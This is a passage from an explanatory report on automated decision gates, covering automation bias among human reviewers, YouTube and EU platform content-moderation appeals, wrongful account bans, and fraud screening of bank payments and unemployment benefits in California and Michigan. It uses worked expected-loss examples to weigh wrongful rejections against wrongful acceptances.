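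A time limit also doesn't ensure that decisions are right, and an insurer short of reviewers can meet it by refusing quickly. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers in three markets denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025. Denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% between insurers, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Differences in patients and treatments may explain part of that range, so it doesn't show how many denials were mistakes. The figures also predate the new limits, so they can't show their effect. CMS requires insurers to give a specific reason for each denial, which helps a doctor correct and resubmit a request while there is still time.

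### Do reviewers correct the gate?

All of this assumes that human review improves the decision. The main reason to doubt that is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A gate creates the same extra effort if reviewers can confirm a rejection with one click but must write an explanation to overturn it.

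Specialists also follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The study puts automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560). The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong, because only those can produce this error. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it under time pressure, their estimates seemed to end up further from the truth.

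*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. They switched to the AI's wrong answer at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%, respectively. The experiment measured only cases where people changed a right answer. In AI gatekeeping, a reviewer is more likely to fail by never forming an opinion and leaving the rejection in place, which the researchers acknowledge they did not measure.

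Other evidence is more favourable to reviewers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested online workers, paid by the task, on questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. Some studies of experts doing their real work did find bias, but it was much weaker.

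Some field evidence also suggests that staff can spot a machine's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), cited by Alves and colleagues, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child-welfare hotline whose software had sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The "la Caixa" reviewers also overruled the algorithms on more than a third of the flagged proposals.

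An override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are doing their job. If reviewers overturn 2% of rejections, the gate may be very accurate, or the reviewers may not be reading the cases. An operator can find out by mixing in cases with known answers and counting how many of the gate's mistakes the reviewers catch.

Reviewers' speed can also suggest whether they are examining each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews concerned treatment patients had already received, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a medical file.

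Reviewers may also have good reasons to hurry. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on a case delays more people when the queue is longer, so the best response is to check fewer of the AI's outputs and spend less time on each check. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of a remaining error falls quickly in the first minutes of a review and then levels off. With invented numbers, an error rate of 20% without review might fall to 8.6% after five minutes and 4.4% after ten, but never below 2%. Halving the time from ten minutes to five would then nearly double the errors that get through. Some of these come back later as complaints or corrections, which lengthen the queue again. This result is theoretical and has no field data behind it, but it suggests that real reviewers may become less accurate as the queue grows. Neither of the main models allows for this, since Lykouris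 and Weng's reviewers are always right and DeCCaF's analysts err at a steady rate.

Reviewers' inattention matters a lot in the invented case. Suppose it is the last hour, the submission is 60% likely to be bad, and the reviewer is certain to answer in time. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the expected loss is 2.7, including the loss assigned to the review itself, compared with 6 for accepting without review. But if the screen shows a provisional rejection and the reviewer confirms it without reading the case more than about 24% of the time, the expected loss is higher than for accepting without review.

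If the screen shows a provisional acceptance, a reviewer who half the time confirms it without reading the case still lowers the expected loss to 4.6. The gate should therefore show reviewers the option with the lower expected loss, or hide its suggestion until they have recorded their own view.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies also do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame, while the agency that chose the system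 and the vendor that built it avoid responsibility.

CRANE's call document fits part of this description. It promised accountable reviewers and a final panel ranking, but these promises did not rule out rejection by software alone.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review and approve the plan. This would shift the burden of proof to the institution from the reviewer, who bears it under laws that merely require a human decision.

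Green may underrate reviewers. The evidence of bias is weaker for experts doing their own jobs, and the hotline workers did notice faulty scores, which is a good reason not to assume that oversight always fails. These differences between reviewers support Green's demand for evidence, because a funder can't tell without testing whether its own reviewers resemble the hotline workers or the pathology experts, whom the AI's advice misled more often than it corrected.

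Defenders of oversight can also say that the right comparison is with the same gate and no reviewer. By that comparison, an imperfect reviewer is better than none only if the reviewer's error rate is low enough. In the last hour of the invented case, a reviewer who errs equally often on good and bad submissions improves on automatic acceptance only if the error rate is below 25%. A careful reviewer easily meets this standard, but a hurried one may not.

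A stronger reply is that reviewers can do things that Green's institutional review can't. They can phone an applicant about a missing document, notice a situation that nobody foresaw, and give reasons to the person affected. A public body that approved an algorithm months earlier can't help someone whose application the gate wrongly rejects an hour before a deadline. Institutional review would still determine whether the funder could use the gate and how many reviewers it had to provide, and with too few reviewers, nobody would have time to phone applicants.

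## Does an appeal repair a wrongful removal of online content?

Under the threshold formula, a gate can reject more freely if someone is likely to catch its mistakes in time. Online platforms remove far more posts than people could check beforehand, so they rely on users to object when the software is wrong. Appeals repair a wrongful removal only if the user files one, the platform decides it correctly, and the post returns while people still want to see it.

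### YouTube's choice in 2020

In spring 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home, leaving far fewer people to check what its software flagged. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let the software remove many videos by itself, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Removing only as much as the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube in effect lowered its rejection threshold, and it knowingly accepted lower accuracy for child safety and violent extremism.

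The first three rows of the table come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the percentages follow from them.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
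| Appeals as a share of removals | just under 3% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's removals doubled, and so did the share of appeals that succeeded, but users still appealed fewer than 3 in 100 removals. There were 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements than in the first quarter, so if nothing else changed, three in four of the additional appeals succeeded. This estimate is rough because the mix of videos probably did change, but it suggests that the extra removals were much less accurate than the usual ones, as YouTube had expected.

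YouTube also tried to limit the damage by adding staff to handle appeals. It did not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. This was a sensible precaution, since a creator can manage without one video for a while but could lose the whole channel after a series of mistaken strikes.

Even so, appeals were a poor substitute for the missing reviewers. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers found that millions of videos flagged by the software broke no rule. Appeals in the second quarter of 2020 restored 161,000 videos. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the software may flag some videos for review that it would never remove by itself. But a reviewer checks a flagged video whether or not its owner complains, while an appeal requires the owner to notice the removal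 and think it worth contesting.

### What the reversal figures measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove or restrict their posts or suspend their accounts. They can complain to the platform, an independent dispute body or a court. Users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms since the law began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, so the platforms were mostly correcting how they had applied their own rules.

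Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate varied widely between platforms. It was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN.

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because most decisions are never appealed. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci collected 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight social media platforms filed in the same half-year. Even if all 45.3 million complaints had concerned those eight platforms, they would equal only about 7% of the records. The records also have gaps, for instance because X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days.

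People who appeal also differ from people who don't. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, and decide every appeal correctly. On the first, an appeal takes one click, so 40 of the wronged users appeal, along with 60 users who did break the rules, and the platform reverses 40% of the removals appealed. The second requires a long form, which only 20 wronged users and 5 others complete, so it reverses 80%. Judged by these rates, the second platform looks twice as inaccurate, although both made 50 mistakes. It also leaves 30 mistakes uncorrected, while the first leaves 10.

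YouTube's appeal figures for 2020 alone leave the rate of wrongful removals very uncertain. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of those it removed. If the videos nobody appealed had been wrongly removed as often as the appealed ones, about half of all removals would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Auditing a random sample of all removals would give a better estimate.

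A failed appeal doesn't prove that the removal was right. The platform is reviewing its own decision, sometimes without hearing the user's side. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Some users may also fear the consequences of complaining. Maynard counted about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube in half a year for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Many of those complaints may have been baseless, but a user with a good case can't be sure that YouTube will recognize it as one.

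### What does restoration restore?

The Commission's total counts a post restored within an hour the same as one restored after six months. More is known about the independent dispute bodies. The largest published caseload is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. The centre reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, and took an average of 65 days to decide a case.

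For some posts, a late restoration is soon enough. A Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes complained to the centre in December 2025 that Facebook had removed a picture even though it was blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre agreed, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The picture was off Facebook for the winter, but the delay did not reduce its value.

Restoring a post after an appeal helps less when the post is about news, because its audience shrinks quickly. Suppose a post about a current event would get 1,000 views on its first day and half as many on each day after that, or about 2,000 in total. If a platform removes it at once and restores it three days later, it misses the days that would have brought 1,750 of those views. After 65 days there is no audience left to recover. A video on how to fix a tap might lose almost nothing, because people search for it all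 year.

YouTube's figures offer a little evidence on lost audiences. Of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2020, 42% had no views and another 24% had between one and ten, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Removing a harmful video before anyone watches it is a success, but when a harmless video is removed that quickly, its owner loses the whole early audience. The view count at removal doesn't show how large that audience would have been.

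In the 2008 US presidential election, the main complaint about the removal of campaign videos from YouTube was the delay in restoring them. Television networks had complained to YouTube under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that encourages platforms to remove material when a rights holder objects, about campaign videos that contained news footage. Both parties had videos removed this way, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (2008). On 13 October, John McCain's campaign wrote to YouTube that its clips each used less than ten seconds of footage, which it considered clear fair use, meaning a use that needs no permission. The campaign could contest a removal, but the law then imposed a wait of 10 to 14 business days before the video returned. The campaign wrote in its letter that "10 days can be a lifetime in a political campaign", as quoted by the Digital Media Law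 Project.

The election was on 4 November. If YouTube took down a clip on the day of the letter and the campaign objected immediately, the clip could return between 27 and 31 October. A clip removed on 21 October or later could not return before election day.

The McCain campaign asked YouTube to review copyright claims against candidates' videos before removing them, according to MediaPost's *McCain Asks YouTube To Review Takedown Policy*. The Christian Science Monitor reported that YouTube declined to favour candidates over other users. In its reply to the campaign, YouTube (2008) recommended suing people who abuse the takedown process, but a lawsuit would hardly have ended before the November election.

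YouTube's concern about fairness was reasonable, since a shop advertising a Christmas sale also has a deadline but has no general counsel to argue its case. That concern supports offering a faster review to anyone who can name a date after which their video is useless, but it does little to justify making everyone wait. Public Citizen similarly asked McCain and Barack Obama, both then senators, to support a change in the law that would help all users.

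These removals may not have involved software, but the same arithmetic applies to an automated gate. With the invented losses of 40 for an unrepaired false rejection and 10 for a false acceptance, suppose 30% of wronged users appeal, the platform recognises its mistake in 80% of those appeals, and half of the restored posts return in time. The chance of a timely repair is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, and the rejection threshold is 0.78. A platform that considered only how well it decides appeals would put the chance at 0.8 and the threshold at 0.44, and would therefore remove posts that it should have left up.

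### Account bans

A mistaken ban usually harms a user more than a mistaken removal, because the user loses their contacts, archive and sometimes income at once. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a permanent ban for the first time in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist, but had serious concerns about how Meta bans people in general.

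The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or believed the reason was wrong. Many had been unable to appeal or to download their content. Many also thought that software alone had made the decision, even on appeal. Because these people chose to comment, their complaints can't show how often Meta is wrong. But the complaints suggest why some mistakes go uncorrected, since a person who doesn't know what they supposedly did can hardly write a persuasive appeal. The Board has no authority to hear these users' cases.

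The Board also criticised the lack of intermediate penalties on Instagram. As a user's violations add up, Meta bars them from broadcasting live for longer and longer periods, but the next step is a permanent ban. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a fixed time, or imposing a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating circumstances. A temporary suspension also ends by itself, so the user gets the account back even if nobody reads their appeal.

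Discord, a chat platform, uses software to compare uploaded images with known harmful material. When the software finds a match, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads until a member of staff has checked the image. In 2026, a bug made it ban the account instead. About 8,200 users lost their accounts between May and early July, and another 200 lost theirs in a single weekend after that, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). The images that triggered the bans included spreadsheets and chessboards, according to the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026).

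The bug also stopped the software from lifting the bans. Discord said in a statement quoted by GMX (2026) that accounts stayed banned even after staff had reviewed and cleared them. An operator that measures only its reviewers' accuracy would miss this failure, because the reviewers were right, so it should also check that the user can log in again. Discord says it has now restored everyone, though users dispute this in a note they added to its announcement.

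### Why a default decision does not prove an error

Users in the EU can appeal a ban to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but the centre needs to see what the user posted, so it asks the platform for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. By March 2026 it had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but had been able to review the content in fewer than 150. Meta's platforms accounted for over 4,600 of the disputes and supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. The platforms sometimes said they could not find the item, or sent only the short description on the user's profile, which was of little use.

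If the platform does not supply the content within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. It made 7,378 of these in the year, or 72% of all its decisions. A default decision shows only that the platform failed to produce the evidence, so the account may still have belonged to a swindler.

Counting defaults as errors greatly changes the results. With defaults included, the centre found against the platforms in 88% of its decisions. It did so in 59% of the 2,907 cases of all kinds in which it saw the content, and in 35% of the few suspensions it could review. Even the 35% may not hold for the other suspensions, because cases in which a platform finds and sends the content may differ from those in which it doesn't.

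The same caution applies to other dispute bodies. Maynard found that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, but that figure probably includes many defaults. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on User Rights, a German body where some of them work. Where User Rights had expected the platform to provide the restricted content, it decided 66% of cases without information from the platform, and it found for the user in nearly all of those.

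Default decisions are still a reasonable rule, since otherwise a platform could win every dispute by staying silent. But the dispute bodies' decisions are not binding, so platforms must engage in good faith but can decline to carry a decision out. Eder and colleagues found that TikTok's handling of disputed content ended up matching User Rights' decisions in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. A user may therefore win by default and remain banned, which means that the rejection stands in practice when a platform does nothing.

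On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding. Within four months, Facebook and Instagram must let people who appeal explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files. This should help people like the Czech photographer, who can point to the rule they followed. However, in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Ströbele Romero (2026) counts unjustified account bans among the unsolved problems.

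### When harmful content stays up

Platforms also leave up much content that breaks their rules. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. For suspected scams it was 80%, though from only 45 cases.

These figures have the same weakness as the reversal rates for removals, because users and campaign groups chose which posts to dispute. Three organisations that monitor hate speech account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of its disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. So the 70% figure shows that platforms have left up many posts that their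 own rules prohibit, but not that they get most hate speech reports wrong.

The centre also reviewed 77 removals for hate speech and overturned 35 of them, so platforms should not simply remove more. To reduce both kinds of error, a platform has to get better at telling abuse from legitimate posts, for instance by hiring reviewers who read Slovak.

Removing a harmful post late may repair as little as restoring a harmless one late. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster doesn't get it back when the platform removes the advertisement. After a Champions League match in March 2026, an organisation reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The centre found that Meta should have removed all 20 comments it had reviewed so far. Several were still online when it published its report, but the players could already have read them on the night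 of the match.

Threats can do the most lasting harm. The Instagram user in the Oversight Board's case had more than 70,000 followers and twice posted a picture of the journalist with a bullseye over her face. She told the Board that his posts had prompted a barrage of threats from others, and that her security measures had restricted her work and private life. The Board cites a survey of women journalists in which more than 40% had suffered offline harm linked to attacks that began online, twice the share in 2020. Deleting the pictures doesn't undo such harm. Because wrongly accepting a threat can do such lasting harm, the threshold formula favours removing a probable threat at once, even if the user would then have to wait for an appeal.

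Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then needed two rounds of review to find the threats. The Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. It also thought the delay was unfair to the man who made the threats, because earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour before Meta banned him permanently.

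## What happens when payments and benefits are blocked on suspicion of fraud?

A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas a platform that wrongly removes a post deprives its author of an audience. Letting a fraudulent payment through can be just as permanent an error, because a bank may be unable to get back money it has sent to a fraudster.

### Scores, bands and base rates

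Fraud-screening software gives each payment a risk score, based on details such as the amount, the recipient and the customer's habits. The operator sets a rule for each band of scores, typically accepting payments with low scores, blocking those with high scores and deferring those in between. The customer often settles a deferred case by answering a text or call from the bank asking whether they made the payment.

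Because fraud is rare, even an accurate model can block mostly honest people. Suppose that 0.2% of a bank's payments are fraudulent, and that its model blocks 90% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million payments, it blocks 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent ones and 9,980 of the 998,000 honest ones, so about 85% of the payments it blocks are honest. Yet it classifies about 99% of all payments correctly, compared with 99.8% for a model that never blocks anything.

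The base rate is the share of cases that are fraudulent. The table shows what the same model does to a million payments at three different base rates.

| Base rate of fraud | Fraudulent payments blocked | Honest payments blocked | Honest share of blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the bank would have to wrongly block fewer than about 1 in 550 honest payments, instead of 1 in 100, for honest payments to make up less than half of those it blocks.

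Blocking payments can be right even when most of them are honest. The average blocked payment in the example has a 15% chance of being fraudulent. For Elkan's $1,000 card payment, the cost formula gave a threshold of about 4% when the bank counted only its own losses, and 67% when refusal also made the cardholder lose a booking. Blocking a payment with a 15% chance of fraud could therefore be right if the customer is buying a television but wrong if they are booking a hotel room.

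The bank can also block only the riskiest suspicious payments and text customers about the rest. Suppose the 1,500 highest-scoring payments among those it now blocks include 1,000 of the frauds. Each of these has a 67% chance of being fraudulent, compared with about 8% for the other 10,280. Texting customers about that larger group spares most of the honest ones a refusal, as long as they see the text in time.

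### Declined payments and blocked accounts

Asking a customer to confirm a payment can still cause trouble if the bank also restricts her account. The Banking Ombudsman's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes the case of a New Zealand customer it calls Isabel. In July 2025, her bank's software flagged a $1,000 cryptocurrency purchase. The bank texted her to confirm it, but also blocked her card and restricted her online banking. She replied promptly and regained access the next morning after speaking to staff. Four weeks later, a $2,000 purchase triggered another block. Blocking everything makes sense if a thief may have the customer's login, but if the bank doubts only one purchase, it can hold that payment and let her keep buying essentials such as food.

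In the UK, HSBC's software flagged a £7,895 payment for a car in March 2025, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5796304*. The buyer rang the bank and was ready to answer questions, but its fraud team had left no notes. The agent who took the call didn't know that a check was pending or that the bank had questions for the buyer, so the call could not settle the case.

These complaints show how a block causes harm but, like appeals against removed posts, they can't show how often banks block honest customers.

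### California's benefit freeze

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million. The department stopped payments on all 1.1 million without first telling the claimants, according to *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature.

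People had to prove their identity through a new verification service to restart their payments. More than half of the claims, 600,000, were legitimate, and the workers who filed them received nothing for several weeks. KPBS (2022), a public broadcaster, reports that the wait was days or weeks.

The department may have made more mistakes than that, because an unverified claim wasn't necessarily fraudulent. By mid-February 2021 the department had classed only 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud, while about 454,000 people had never opened the email asking them to verify their identity, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Fraudsters had good reason to ignore the email, but the Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many honest workers had little reason to reply because they had already used up their benefits, and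 that others may have given up after failing to send in documents.

The department did have a serious fraud problem. The California State Auditor found that it took no substantial action to improve fraud detection until months into the pandemic, and paid about $10.4 billion on claims it later decided might be fraudulent. Most of the fraud was in temporary federal programmes that lacked the basic safeguards of the regular state programme. Official estimates imply that fraud accounted for about 13% of the $146 billion in federal benefits and 4% of the $35 billion in state benefits. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the state figure could be as low as 0.3%.

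If the shares of claims were similar to these shares of money, the model in the example would be wrong on 7% of the federal claims it blocked and, at the lowest estimate, on nearly 80% of the state claims it blocked. An agency that screens both programmes therefore needs to account for the programme when it estimates p.

The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the department should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, 30 more days of payments come to about $1,400 per claim. The delay would have cost about $700 million if all 500,000 unverified claims were fraudulent and still being paid.

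On those assumptions, a flagged claim was 45% likely to be bad. Freezing it at once was the better choice only if several weeks without benefits would cause an honest worker less than about $1,200 of harm, after any back payment. The harm might be below that for someone with savings and far above it for someone facing eviction. The assumptions also favour freezing, since some of the unverified claims were probably honest and many may have had no benefits left to pay. The case for giving notice is therefore strong, though notice would have cost something.

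The department's deadlines for identity documents did harm on a larger scale. During the pandemic it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, on the grounds that the worker had not responded to requests for information. In almost all of these cases, the worker had not sent further identity documents in time or the department had been unable to process them. Each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail during this period. In effect, the department rejected claims by default when a deadline passed, and it caused some of the missed deadlines itself. Only about 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78% of their cases.

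### Michigan's MiDAS

While California's freeze stopped payments to people who were still claiming, Michigan demanded money from people its software had flagged as having already committed unemployment fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the findings of the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and that the state had automatically imposed large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

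Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives separate results for findings made by the computer alone and those the agency had also referred to an investigator.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud reversed |
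|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A figure of 93% also circulates. It comes from an earlier review that had covered only 22,427 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software could therefore correctly detect an overpayment but wrongly label it fraud. A gate that can impose penalties for fraud needs evidence of intent, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of it.

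In other cases, the problem was in the wage records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. Suppose someone works for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The agency can't tell from the quarterly total which weeks the wages came from, but it could find out by phoning the employer.

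The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human review prevented some mistakes, although the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. The agency still reversed 44% of the findings in that group, so adding a person did not make the process reliable. Appeals did not make up for this, because they had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, while about thirteen times as many went unappealed.

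The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action alleging that the false accusations had led it to seize people's property without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). The court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the last of the findings. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, an average of about $6,250 each before legal fees.

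Money can repay a fine or the interest on a loan that someone took out to get by, but it can't return a home that a family lost because the state had taken the rent money, or undo years of living under an accusation of fraud. Michigan's settlement included both economic and hardship payments, but *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval* (Michigan Attorney General, 2023) accepted that it "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

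### Holding a payment that nobody could call back

If a benefits office pays a claimant it doubts for another month and the claim is fraudulent, it loses one month's benefit, whereas a bank that sends a customer's savings to a fraudster may lose all of them at once.

Since 30 October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a suspicious outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. Those grounds must rest on facts. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions but is not necessarily suspicious. The rule covers sterling payments within the UK, but not those the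 recipient initiates, such as card purchases.

The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. Once it has established that it should make the payment, it must do so without waiting for the four days to end. By the end of the next business day, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from them, unless it suspects the payer is involved in the fraud. If the bank is still suspicious after four days, it can't extend the hold and must either send the payment or refuse it under its ordinary terms.

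When a transfer has no due date, holding it has a lower expected loss than sending it immediately. Suppose a £1,000 transfer is 15% likely to be fraudulent, like the average blocked payment in the earlier example. Sending it has an expected loss of £150. If a day's hold and a phone call cost £10 in staff time and annoyance, and the call exposes four frauds in five, the expected loss falls to £40.

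When a bank holds a suspicious payment, much depends on what it asks the customer. In April 2025 NatWest's business in Jersey held a customer's £1,075 rental deposit overnight and released it after speaking to her. She later complained that the bank had failed to protect her from a fraudster, according to CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision*. A deceived customer will sincerely confirm that the payment is genuine, so the bank has to ask questions that could reveal the deception, such as whether the customer has seen the flat.

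Some respondents to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation warned that a payer who trusts a fraudster may pay through another bank. The final guidance clarifies that banks may try to talk the customer out of paying.

### Ten seconds for an instant transfer

In the EU, an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day (EUbusiness, *Euro money transfers to arrive 'within ten seconds'*). If the payer's bank has received no confirmation by then, it must restore the payer's account to its earlier state (Lexgo, *Publication in the Official Journal of the European Union*). Nobody can review a payment in ten seconds, so q is zero in the deferral formula and every doubtful case gets the timeout default.

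According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), banks were screening both parties to every transfer against sanctions lists, which flagged a very large number of payments. The large majority turned out to involve nobody on the lists. Banks had no time to find this out for instant transfers, so they rejected the ones that were flagged.

The EU solved this by moving the check outside the ten seconds. Banks must now screen their own customers against the lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant transfer against them. Similarly, the payer's bank must check the recipient's name before the payer authorises a transfer. Checking earlier works when a bank can establish the relevant fact in advance. It is less useful against a fraudster who has just persuaded someone to pay, because the name may match and neither party has to be on a list.

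When doubt remains, rejecting an instant transfer is usually the safer default, since an honest payer can try again or send an ordinary transfer. Future EU rules will probably strengthen the incentive to block. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the agreed payments law will require the recipient's bank to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, and will require a bank without appropriate fraud prevention to cover its customers' losses. The law still needed formal approval when Garg (2026) reported on the final texts at the end of April.

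### When a hold makes a house purchase fail

The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4919193* describes a Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) customer, Mrs W, who agreed in 2022 to buy a property abroad for $270,000 and paid a $10,000 deposit. By 10 May she had told the bank to send the balance, which was due on 20 May. But RBS was reviewing her account and had blocked it, and for at least two weeks the bank seems to have been waiting for one manager to act. The seller extended the deadline twice, finally to 10 June, and then sold to someone else. RBS unblocked the account three days later.

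The ombudsman decided that RBS was entitled to carry out the review but should have finished it sooner. RBS had to pay Mrs W £8,198.74 for the lost deposit, plus interest, and £1,000 for distress. She received nothing for the £30,000 she believed the property had gained in value, partly because she still had her money and could have bought something else.

Suppose a bank has to decide about a payment like this on the last possible day, with nobody free to review it. If the bank sends a fraudulent payment, the loss is the whole balance, worth about £213,000 at the exchange rate implied by the deposit. The loss from holding an honest payment is about £9,200 by the ombudsman's reckoning. The cost formula therefore favours holding the payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, or above about 16% if the £30,000 is added to the £9,200.

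With a 10% chance of fraud and the lower estimate of harm, sending the payment has an expected loss of about £21,300 and holding it about £8,300. The bank should therefore hold it, although nine in ten such buyers are honest and will lose the property. The deadline matters less here than it did for the law firm's caller, because the sum at risk is much larger than the deposit. A family that has already moved out of its old home could suffer far more than Mrs W did. If a failed purchase would do £100,000 of harm, the threshold for holding the payment rises to a 32% chance of fraud.

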